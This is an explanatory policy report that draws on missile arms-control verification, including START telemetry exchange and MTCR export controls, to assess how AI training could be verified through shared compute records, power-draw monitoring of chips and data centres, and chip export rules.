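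Soviet and American recorders differed, so each government had to demonstrate its tapes and playback machines and let the other side acquire the machines, with training and spare parts if requested. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side could complain, and the sender had 45 days to explain the problem or supply a better copy. Without these rules, a government could have handed over every tape on time and still kept the other side from reading them.

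The treaty also allowed some secrecy. Each side could encrypt or encapsulate data in up to 11 tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. Encapsulation was mainly for the part of re-entry when hot, charged gas around the re-entry vehicle blocks radio signals. Each side could encrypt only in certain tests, and only data from the front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles, after it separated from the rest of the missile. Neither side could encrypt data about how the stages worked.

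Under the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, only the country that supplied flight-test data could release it publicly, unless it and the receiving country agreed otherwise. This protected missile designs from third countries, but it also meant that outsiders had to trust the two governments' conclusions.

### When a missile launched a satellite

START I classified missiles by type rather than purpose. If a type had ever been flown or deployed as a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon, even one that carried a satellite. Russia could convert its SS-18 missiles into Dnepr launchers, which put satellites into orbit from 1999, but the treaty still applied to them. Russian Life (2009) notes that both sides also had to announce such launches in advance.

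The telemetry rules also applied to the satellite until it reached orbit or escape velocity. After that, its owner could encrypt everything it sent, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. Owners of communications satellites could therefore keep their customers' messages secret, while the other side could still follow the rocket and its payload on the way up.

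The treaty also limited where missiles could launch satellites. Each country could have no more than five such sites, with at most 20 silos, pads and other launch positions in total, and could not test missiles with re-entry vehicles there. A site could hold no more missiles than it had launch positions, which made it harder to stockpile weapons by calling them space launchers. Most retired missile types were exempt from that limit.

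Inspectors had no general right to visit space launch sites. When Russia turned part of its Nenoksa missile test range into one, Russia and the United States arranged a single visit to that area, according to the US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000). Checks on satellite launches therefore relied heavily on the telemetry rules.

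START did not cover two American rockets, Pegasus and STARS. Pegasus, which drops from an aircraft and carries small satellites into orbit, was a new design with no history as a weapon. In January 1991 the United States told Soviet negotiators that the treaty would not cover it, and they agreed. STARS, a research rocket, used the first two stages of the retired Polaris A-3 missile with a new third stage. Both governments accepted that the extra stage made it a different rocket, so it was exempt.

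The negotiators also planned for mobile vehicles that could launch satellites, which neither side had at the time. According to *Agreed Statements*, the vehicles and their rockets would have to look different from missiles to the other side's satellites, and their numbers could "not exceed space launch requirements". The statement did not specify how many spare rockets were allowed. These conditions resemble Peter Zimmerman's later signs of a peaceful programme.

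### New START's smaller exchange

When START I was about to expire, the United States and Russia disagreed over how much telemetry the next treaty should cover. According to a commentary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia objected to sharing data because it was developing new missiles and the United States was not. Equal rules would have revealed more about Russia's future forces than about America's. The commentary also argued that verifying a simpler treaty would require less data, even if intelligence agencies would have liked to keep receiving it.

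The second argument was sound. New START, which took effect in February 2011, had no limit on throw-weight. It counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check directly, so there was less need to use test flights to work out how many each missile could carry.

The new exchange covered an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the two governments met early each year to agree on the number, and then each chose which of its own launches to share. A country could encrypt the data from any launch it did not plan to share.

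This made the exchange a weak check on cheating. Suppose a country tests 20 missiles in a year and only one flight would reveal a violation. If its rival chose five flights at random, it would have a 25% chance of getting that one. Under New START, the testing country could choose which flights to share and leave that one out.

The telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, also required less data than START I. It kept the requirements for recordings, a guide to their format and help with playback. It did not require an acceleration profile, or the names and conversion factors that START I had required for acceleration and releases. It also excluded all data originating in re-entry vehicles or "in other objects" that a missile was delivering into the upper atmosphere or space.

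START I required the parties to share telemetry recorded from a satellite on its way to orbit, but New START did not. Before New START took effect, the US Senate also wanted the president to certify that the United States would not have to share telemetry from satellite launches that used the first stage of an existing missile. The payload best distinguishes a satellite launch from a weapon test, so New START's data exchange left out some of the most useful evidence of a rocket's purpose.

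The exchange of telemetry under New START ended in practice in 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February, and in June the United States announced that it would stop providing telemetry in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

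New START had no successor, so the legal limits on both countries' deployed missiles and warheads ended that day, along with the obligations to exchange data, accept inspections and not interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Neither country had to share telemetry any longer, and the treaty no longer restricted how they could hide it. The separate 1988 agreement on launch notices did not expire with the treaty.

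### Why telemetry would not expose a hidden weapons programme

The United States and Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads and knew each other's main missile types. They used telemetry to check the features of declared missiles, and neither START treaty was designed to detect a military programme hidden within a civilian space programme. Under START I, a country would not have had to share data on a new launcher that had never flown as a weapon, as the case of Pegasus shows.

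Wider sharing could still help with a programme like Iran's. With an acceleration record from the Simorgh, analysts could better estimate what the rocket could carry and check whether its upper stages had the low thrust that Michael Elleman described. But they would learn nothing from it about re-entry, or about what Iran planned to do with its engineers' experience.

### What an AI data exchange could copy

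An AI agreement could require developers to share records of large training runs with a rival government or an international body. Much of START I's design for sharing flight-test data would apply, since both exchanges have to reveal enough for verification without giving away the whole technology.

| START I's rule | Problem it addressed | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Share data on acceleration, stage separation and releases | Asking for particular data could expose intelligence methods | List the chip counts, running times and operations that developers must record |
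| Explain the format and provide playback equipment | A complete tape could still be unreadable | Agree on units, sample files and software for reading them |
| Ban encryption and jamming, with limited exceptions | The testing side could hide the data that mattered | Ban switching off or altering the agreed counters |
| Let only the supplier publish the data | Third countries could learn about missile designs | Keep developers' records from competitors and the public |

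The list of measurements is probably the most important feature. Without one, an AI agreement could repeat the SALT II dispute, with one government complaining that data is missing but refusing to say which data. The agreement would also have to require developers to make the listed measurements, since a developer with poor records could otherwise share all of them and reveal very little.

An AI agreement would have to define units of computation as carefully as the missile treaties dealt with data tapes. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. A record of "10^25 operations" would be ambiguous unless the parties had agreed on how to count each kind. Like START I, the agreement could require each side to provide a sample record soon after signing, so that the parties could find such problems before the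 first real exchange.

Developers could keep the model weights, training data and customers' prompts secret, much as a country under START I could send the other side a missile's pump temperature without labeling it. A record of chip use would be enough to check compliance with a limit on training compute, but it would not show whether the model was for a hospital or an army.

Exceptions to data sharing would be riskier for AI than for missiles. When a country encrypted data from a missile's front section, its rival could still follow the stages and study other tests. But one exempt training run could produce a complete forbidden model, which its owner could then copy as often as it liked. An AI agreement might let developers hide some details of a run, but it could not safely exempt a few large runs from the exchange.

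The hardest feature to copy for AI is the independent check on the recordings. A missile broadcasts its telemetry, so the other side could compare the recordings it was given with its own interceptions. Under New START, the testing side gave the radio frequencies in advance for launches whose data it might share, partly to make this comparison easier. A data centre does not broadcast its records, and a developer could edit them before handing them over. A rival would need other evidence to compare them with, such as measurements from the chips.

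An AI exchange would also need to share data sooner than New START did. Under that treaty, data from a launch in January might not arrive until May of the following year. The delay was tolerable because missiles take years to develop and deploy. An army could start using a copy of a newly trained model within days, so the records would need to arrive during the training run or very soon after it.

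## Measuring what AI chips are doing

An inspector who does not trust a developer's records of a training run could check them against physical measurements of the chips. Every operation uses electricity, and different jobs load a chip differently. Workload classification means inferring from outside measurements what kind of job a chip is running.

Before 2026, researchers had mostly tested ways of measuring what AI chips are doing on operators who weren't trying to hide anything. In April 2026, Ansari cited classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but found no systematic test of them against deliberate evasion. No one had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, either. Five studies between June and November filled part of that gap.

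### Why training and inference leave different traces

During inference, a chip only calculates the model's output. During training, it also calculates how each weight should change and then updates the weights, so it uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. The update needs little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops. Training also takes up more memory, because the chip has to store the planned changes as well as the weights.

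During inference, reading a user's prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer one token at a time depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. A busy server handles many requests that start and finish at different times, so its total power use varies irregularly.

Power use follows a steadier rhythm in a large training run. Thousands of chips work on separate batches of data at high power. They then exchange their results over the network, at lower power, before any of them can begin the next batch. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, estimate that this cycle repeats about once a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses a range of one to ten seconds per cycle, and estimates that the power drawn by 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would swing by about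 67 megawatts (MW) in each cycle. A swing that large is detectable well beyond the chips.

### Where a sensor could go

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings and a 150 MW power supply. The electricity passes through 60 main switchboards, then through smaller panels to the racks that hold the servers. A sensor could go at any of these levels. The table shows roughly how many chips each sensor would cover if the chips were spread evenly.

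| Place | Chips covered | Who could take the reading | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | 1 | A cloud company watching its customers, or the operator | An operator could falsify its own readings |
| Chip's power cable | 1 | An inspector with access to the server | Needs a probe for every chip checked |
| Rack | 36 | The operator, or an inspector who adds a meter | Existing meters may be too slow |
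| Main switchboard | About 1,400 | An inspector with access to the building | Different jobs may overlap |
| Building's power supply | About 17,000 | An inspector or the power company | Different jobs and cooling equipment overlap |
| Grid substation | A whole site or more | The grid operator | Readings are coarse |

Inspectors who measure further from the chips need fewer sensors and less access, but get a less detailed signal. Existing meters may not be good enough, because engineers chose them for other purposes. Meta's rack meters average power over one second, and their readings were consistently too high.

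### Counters already in the chip

Nvidia's chips report their own power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

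Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees. It correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second recordings as training or not training. It missed about 1% of the training recordings and wrongly labelled about 3% of the others as training. When they left one type of chip out of the examples it learned from and then tested it on that type, it was right more than 99% of the time.

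In each of five rounds, they then invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier caught all training disguised in ways it had seen before, and an average of 92% when the kind of disguise was new. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the classifier, it caught only 43–87%. This lower range is a better guide to how the classifier would do against a government, which would keep its methods secret. Training across several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more, although the largest servers in the study had only eight chips.

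All of these results assume that the counter readings have not been falsified. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because they do not control the machine. But a government that monitors its own chips and reports the readings to a rival could change the software that reads the counters, so the rival would need tamper-resistant hardware or a separate sensor.

### A probe on the power cable

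Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a separate sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, in five-second traces. The 930 traces covered 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI jobs, including idling. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

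The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and the classifier did almost as well with 1 in 256 of the readings, so an inspector could use a much slower probe. But Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace included at least one complete update. In a large run with a cycle of up to ten seconds, a five-second trace could contain no complete update, so inspectors would have to record longer.

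Another 680 traces recorded training that was disguised in one of four ways. When the classifier's examples did not include a disguise, it still caught at least 99% of the training traces for three of the four disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98%, though Gargiulo and Kulp had designed the rule with that disguise in mind. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

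A fast probe this close to a chip could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design, recover its weights and reconstruct users' text. An operator would have good reason to refuse such a probe if a rival kept the raw recordings.

### Checking declared work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may fail when an operator trains in an unfamiliar way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the reverse approach, in which an inspector records the operator's declared work and treats anything different as suspicious.

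Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was inference and idling. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a typical delay of three seconds. (An alarm was already active at the start of 47 of them, and Kimpson counted these as detected.)

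The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half-hour of inference, though with so little data the true rate for a busy chip could still be as high as six an hour.

The method also depends on a complete and clean recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice. Including training in the recording was more dangerous, because the monitor could then let hidden training pass without an alarm. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. They would also need several recording sessions, since a monitor based on a single day's recordings flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on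 other days.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all of the declared prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both teams used the same type of chip but different models and recording equipment. An inspector moving from one data centre to another would face differences at least as large, so the 97% accuracy may not hold at a new site.

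### Measuring a whole building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect training by metering power farther from the chips, at the building's supply. There, the main sign of training is the regular cycle in which chips compute and then exchange results. The cycle speeds up and slows down during a run, so they used a sonar method that tracks a tone as its pitch changes. They had no measurements from a large data centre, so they tested the method on simulated power data, using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference.

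When the simulated operator was not hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%, so Meta's existing rack meters would be too slow.

The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding a run. Only one worked well, and its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught 87% of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small real experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard. But that model had only 30 million weights, and the increase might be different for a very large one.

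An operator may also smooth its power use for innocent reasons, because large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues reported that smoothing at Meta's data centre removed the training pulses completely. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a completely flat load, which would leave their method with no cycle to follow.

Grid operators may be able to detect a training job that a developer has spread over several sites. The sites have to wait for one another, so their power should rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, proposed an index of how much of the variation at different substations follows one shared pattern. For three equally variable sites, with the same correlation *r* between each pair, it is:

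index = (1 + 2*r*) / 3

The index is one-third if the sites vary independently and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.7 gives an index of 0.8. In tests on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the index separated shared episodes from normal operation much better than chance.

The index uses the one-second readings that grid operators already collect, so it would need no new sensors. However, Chaudhary and colleagues designed it to protect the grid, and for shared changes lasting 10–30 seconds. If real sites exchange results about once a second, as in Ko and Zhu's model, one-second readings may be too coarse. Several sites could also share a pattern for reasons unrelated to training.

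### What a detection proves

In the building study, Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that were not training: a non-AI calculation that repeated at a similar pace to training, inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, a power controller cycling up and down, and two loads that went through some or all of the steps of training without producing a trained model. They tested three detection rules, each set to give false alarms for only 1% of ordinary inference. Every rule classified all five loads as training in 97–100% of recordings.

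Better software could not fix this, because a detector that relies on a power meter can't distinguish between two jobs whose power use changes in the same way over time. A detection therefore proves that a job with a power pattern like training's was running, but not that anyone trained a model. The 1% false-alarm rate also applies only to the kind of inference in the simulation. A law-abiding site that runs large batches of requests on a fixed schedule might set off far more alarms.

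An alarm from Kimpson's monitor proves even less about training, because it shows only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but is not itself a finding of cheating.

### Estimating how much computation took place

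To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors also need to know how many operations the chips performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well this number can be estimated from energy use. On an Nvidia A100, they found that a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved.

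Suppose a meter showed that a cluster of these chips had spent 50 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10^14 joules, on arithmetic. The number of operations could lie anywhere between these two figures:

1.8 × 10^14 / (2.19 × 10^-12) ≈ 8 × 10^25

1.8 × 10^14 / (1.10 × 10^-12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

The same reading could come from a run below California's threshold of 10^26 operations or from one well above it.

This uncertainty makes it possible to hide work. Kimpson and colleagues expressed the amount of hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than others. The worst case may be too pessimistic, but in a trial they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity without using more energy than the declared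 work could explain.

With every extra check considered, the worst case fell to 0.059. The largest reduction came from inspectors re-running the declared work on their own chips. Re-running helps only if inspectors also know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of checking that speed is ready for use. Some of the remaining reduction came from assumptions about the kind of work an operator would hide, and a real cheater might not fit them.

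In a country with 1 million chips, even 5.9% would come to about 520 million chip-hours a year, enough for six runs like the 83-million-chip-hour example used earlier. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues calculated the limit for one chip, not for a whole facility.

### From one chip to a working cluster

The largest machines in these hardware experiments had eight chips, while Meta's cluster has about 10,000 times as many. Results from single chips cannot be scaled up directly, because the evidence of training depends on how far away it is measured. A probe beside a chip can detect the brief weight update, while a meter on the building detects the pause when thousands of chips exchange results, a pause that does not occur when a chip trains alone. In the building study, a single A100's power changed by only a few watts over its training cycle.

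The signal should be much stronger in a large cluster. Meta's engineers saw large swings across the whole data centre, which supports this, but they were trying to manage the swings, not to pick out a hidden run among other jobs. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on real training across many chips, but do not yet have the equipment. A company or government with a large cluster could test it much sooner.

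Inspectors would not need to put a probe on every chip. If a hidden run used 10% of a cluster's chips, 44 probes on randomly chosen chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one that was taking part:

1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99

The operator must not be able to choose which chips have probes or keep the run off those chips, so inspectors would probably need to move the probes without warning.

### Which agreements could use these methods

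None of these methods can distinguish civilian from military work. Training a model on medical records can involve the same steps at the same pace as training one on intercepted messages, and a single run can serve both purposes. Similarly, a booster's exhaust can reveal its propellant but not its payload. Much military use of AI is also inference, so an agreement limited to training would allow it. Kimpson's monitor might confirm that a chip was running its declared model, but it could not show whether the questions came from a doctor or an army officer.

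The methods are more useful for agreements that do not depend on what the AI is for. The simplest rule to check would be one that allows a particular data centre to run inference but not to train models. Rahman and Tajdari point to a proposed international agreement that would restrict or ban training above a compute threshold while allowing inference. The operator of a site declared as inference-only would have to explain any sign of training.

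The task is harder where an agreement permits small training runs. A building meter would also detect permitted fine-tuning, and energy use is too imprecise a measure to show whether a run near the limit had crossed it. Inspectors would have to combine meter readings with declared chip-hours and other records. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and learn from the best ones.

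Power meters could also make advance notices of training runs more credible. An inspector could check whether a declared run started and stopped on the announced dates, and could ask about unannounced power use that looked like training. A missing notice would then be more suspicious at metered sites, but inspectors would still have to find any data centre that a government had not declared.

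## Controlling the supply of rocket technology, AI chips and model weights

Governments whose companies make rockets or chips can refuse to export them without the buyer's consent, but they need other suppliers to refuse as well. When they allow a sale for civilian use, they also need a way to tell whether the buyer sticks to that use.

### How the Missile Technology Control Regime works

The main suppliers of rocket technology coordinate their export rules through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the Group of Seven countries set up in 1987 and which now has 35 partners. *The Expansion of the NewSpace Industry and Missile Technology Proliferation Risks* (Brockmann and Héau, 2024) describes it as an informal political understanding. The partners agree by consensus on guidelines and a list of controlled items, and each partner issues or refuses its own export licences.

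The strictest controls, known as Category I, cover any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as far enough to matter in a compact region such as the Korean Peninsula. A rocket's category depends on its capability rather than the seller's description, so a rocket advertised as carrying 1,000 kg for 250 km is in Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km.

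Space launchers are included, and nearly all of them are well over the line. If air resistance and the Earth's curvature are ignored, the speed needed to travel 300 km is:

√(9.81 m/s² × 300,000 m) ≈ 1,700 m/s

Travelling 300 km takes less than a quarter of the speed needed for a low orbit, so a rocket that can orbit even a small satellite could probably carry 500 kg that far.

Category I also covers rocket stages, engines, guidance systems and re-entry vehicles. The partners apply a "strong presumption of denial" to all of these, meaning they approve exports only in exceptional circumstances. They have promised never to export factories for making them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, and rockets that can fly 300 km only with a lighter payload. Partners consider most of these exports case by case.

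Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann and Markus Schiller quote the guidelines as "not designed to impede national space programs", provided that those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Most space programmes could, so this assurance gives them little protection.

When an MTCR partner approves a sensitive export, the buyer's government promises to use the item only for the stated purpose. The supplier is responsible for checking this because the MTCR has no inspectors. *Application of Verification to Dual-Use Technology Export Controls and Related Issues* (Harvey, 1994) explains how the United States handled dual-use exports in 1992. The buyer named the end use, agreed not to divert or resell the item, and accepted inspections. Trade officials from the embassy, or teams sent from Washington,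 could visit before the licence was issued or after the goods arrived. Harvey called the enforcement staff "woefully undermanned".

Harvey also expected these checks to become less useful. They work best when civilian and military factories are separate, but the US armed forces were starting to rely more on commercial technology, and Russian civilian industry had largely grown out of the defence industry. If a factory serves both civilian and military customers, an inspector who finds an imported machine there can't tell from its location alone what it is used for.

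### Russia's engines for India

In January 1991 the Soviet space company Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency, ISRO, rocket engines and the technology to make more. ISRO wanted them for the upper stage of a launcher that could put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burned extremely cold liquids, in this case hydrogen and oxygen.

The United States objected that the engines belonged in Category I. The MTCR's threshold for a rocket engine is a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Russian engine produced about 70,000 newtons of thrust for roughly 700 seconds:

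70,000 × 700 ≈ 49 million newton-seconds

It was therefore more than 40 times over the line. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both Glavkosmos and ISRO, although neither Russia nor India belonged to the MTCR. (Harvey's notes from that month call ISRO "the Indian missile research organization", a telling slip.)

The engine would have made a very poor missile engine. Liquid hydrogen boils away even more readily than liquid oxygen, which the United States had already abandoned for its own missiles. India was already building its Agni missiles with solid fuel. The United States had a better argument about the production technology, because skills in making pumps, welding tanks and testing engines can carry over to other liquid-fuel rockets.

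A senior adviser to President Yeltsin called for close international supervision of the sale, but this did little to reassure Washington. Harvey saw advantages in letting the sale go ahead, because it would earn money for Russia's struggling space industry and give its engineers less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. Harvey also thought the jet engines the United States was supplying for an Indian combat aircraft might improve India's ability to deliver weapons more than any missile programme would.

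In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the production technology and deliver only finished engines to India. The United States offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and cooperation on a space station, and Russia joined the MTCR in 1995. India received seven complete upper stages, and the first flew in 2001. India's own cryogenic engine failed in flight in 2010 and first succeeded in January 2014.

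By then India had tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 km, in April 2012. American pressure had probably delayed India's civilian launcher by years, with no visible effect on its long-range missiles. Nobody can know what Indian engineers would have done with the Russian methods, but their choice of solid fuel suggests that the missiles did not depend on this technology.

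The compromise itself was sensible because a supplier can count finished engines, and each can be used only once, but a buyer keeps production technology and can apply it to other rockets without telling anyone.

### What American companies taught China

In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on China's Long March rockets because the launches were cheap. In January 1995 one of the rockets exploded while carrying a satellite built by Hughes. In February 1996 another, carrying a satellite built by Loral, veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village, killing at least six people. Insurers then wanted outside experts to review China's explanation before the insurers would cover another launch.

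Chinese engineers blamed the 1996 crash on a broken wire in one part of the guidance platform, the unit that senses which way the rocket is pointing. A review team led by Loral doubted that this could explain all the telemetry and suggested looking at other parts of the platform. The team sent its draft report to China before the State Department had approved it. The Chinese engineers later traced the fault to a different part. Hughes had also discussed its findings about the rocket's nose cone with China after the 1995 explosion.

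A select committee of the US House of Representatives investigated both cases. Its 1999 report concluded that the companies had passed on information without the required licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable. Loral later settled the government's case for $20 million, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million.

The military benefit was harder to establish. A warhead does not need the large nose cone that protects a satellite, so better nose cones had limited use for a missile force. The committee thought a similar guidance platform might be useful in a future mobile missile. Scholars at Stanford University replied that the report's evidence of harm was weak.

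The general lesson in how to investigate a failure probably mattered more. An engineer who learns to test an explanation against every telemetry reading can do the same after a failed missile test. From late 1996 to 2009, China launched about 75 Long March rockets without a failure. But Chinese managers had also overhauled their quality control, so outsiders cannot tell how much the American advice contributed.

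Hughes and Loral had an honest civilian reason to help, since they wanted their next satellites to reach orbit. But they couldn't make the launcher more reliable without teaching something that might also help missile engineers. A government monitor can stop an engineer from discussing warheads but can't limit general skills to civilian use. The same probably applies to AI companies that advise a foreign customer on how to keep a very large training run from crashing.

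Congress responded by moving satellite licences from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department in 1999. A European manufacturer then built satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. Congress relaxed the rules in 2013, though not for launches in China.

### What Iraq could and could not buy

Peter Zimmerman argued that Iraq's experience shows other countries cannot keep older missile technology from a determined government. Iraq had bought more than 800 Scud missiles, with a range of about 300 km, from the Soviet Union. In the 1980s its engineers roughly doubled the range by fitting a lighter warhead and longer propellant tanks, which they at first cut from other Scuds. Iraq bought machine tools and parts from European companies, sometimes through front companies.

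Sanctions after the 1991 Gulf War did not end this trade. In 1995, while UN inspectors were working in the country, Iraqi buyers obtained guidance gyroscopes taken from scrapped Russian submarine missiles. A few years later Iraq imported several hundred engines made for old Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. These parts were not advanced technology, and they were easy to find because old weapons leave behind large stocks of spares.

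Iraq did much worse with a harder project, the Condor II, a two-stage missile with a planned range of up to 1,000 km. In the 1980s it helped pay for the missile, which Argentina and Egypt were also developing. The project depended on European companies for its solid-fuel and guidance technology. MTCR members pressed those companies and Argentina to stop, and Argentina gave up the missile in the early 1990s. Iraq was left with expensive factories but never got the missile. Money troubles and a change of government in Argentina also contributed to the project's failure.

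Harvey's analysis fits both outcomes. Harvey found that export controls could not stop countries from modifying or copying Scuds, but could make it harder to develop missiles with ranges above 1,000 km or errors smaller than about 0.3% of their range. Controls could also make missiles less reliable and more expensive. The most useful import was experienced people, who are much harder to control than engines.

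Harvey also forecast what different countries would be able to build ten years later. Harvey expected Iran and Pakistan to be copying Scuds and making short-range solid-fuel missiles, but in 1998 both tested missiles based on a North Korean design with ranges above 1,000 km. Brazil and South Africa were forecast to have nearly the capability that the United States had in the early 1960s, but both abandoned their long-range missile plans. In these cases, a willing supplier outside the MTCR or a government's change of mind mattered more than technical difficulty.

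### The growth of commercial launch companies

The number of possible suppliers has grown since then. Brockmann and Héau surveyed 84 countries and found more than 600 space companies that develop, test, make or market missile-related technology. They also counted 118 active projects to build small launchers in 28 countries. Of these, 94 were in MTCR partner countries and 24 were outside the regime.

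The survey included 49 countries outside the MTCR, four of which have promised to follow its guidelines. More than half of the 49 had relevant companies, but only slightly more than a third had adopted a current or previous version of the MTCR's control list. China has more such companies than any other country outside the regime.

Brockmann and Schiller think a buyer is more likely to want one missing technology than a complete launcher. A government could order a part for its space agency and pass it to a missile factory, or invest in a struggling start-up and ask to see its designs. Small launch companies often fail, and then their equipment goes up for sale and their engineers lose their jobs. Some of their newer methods, such as 3D printing of metal parts, are not on the control list. A few companies are designing solid-fuel launchers that can fly from a truck at short notice, which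 removes two of the outward differences between launchers and missiles.

The United States has loosened its own export rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration made it easier to approve some Category I exports to trusted partners, including for their space programmes. In September 2025 the Trump administration began to treat large military drones more like aircraft than like missiles. Both changes help allies, but they make it harder to persuade other suppliers to take a presumption of denial seriously.

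### The rules on AI chips

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than rocket parts do. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the best ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those. The United States has used this concentration since October 2022 to restrict chip exports to China, and has changed the rules many times.

The current rules measure chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

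989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rule on selling chips like the H200 to China. Until January 2026 the bureau, which issues export licences for the Commerce Department, applied a presumption of denial to these sales. It now considers them case by case if the chips' TPP is below 21,000 and their memory speed is under a set limit.

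The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- its shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments to American customers
- the sale does not break the rules against military uses and users
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

A laboratory can check the speed of a sample of chips, but no one can test in advance whether a chip's owner will put it to military use.

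In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

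Being on that list does not by itself prevent a company from buying chips. Most people know Tencent for its games and messaging service, and its chips could well serve those. But its promise of civilian use would probably mean little to the Pentagon, which believes Tencent also works for the army. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the bureau's head pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which would have left them less time to look into buyers.

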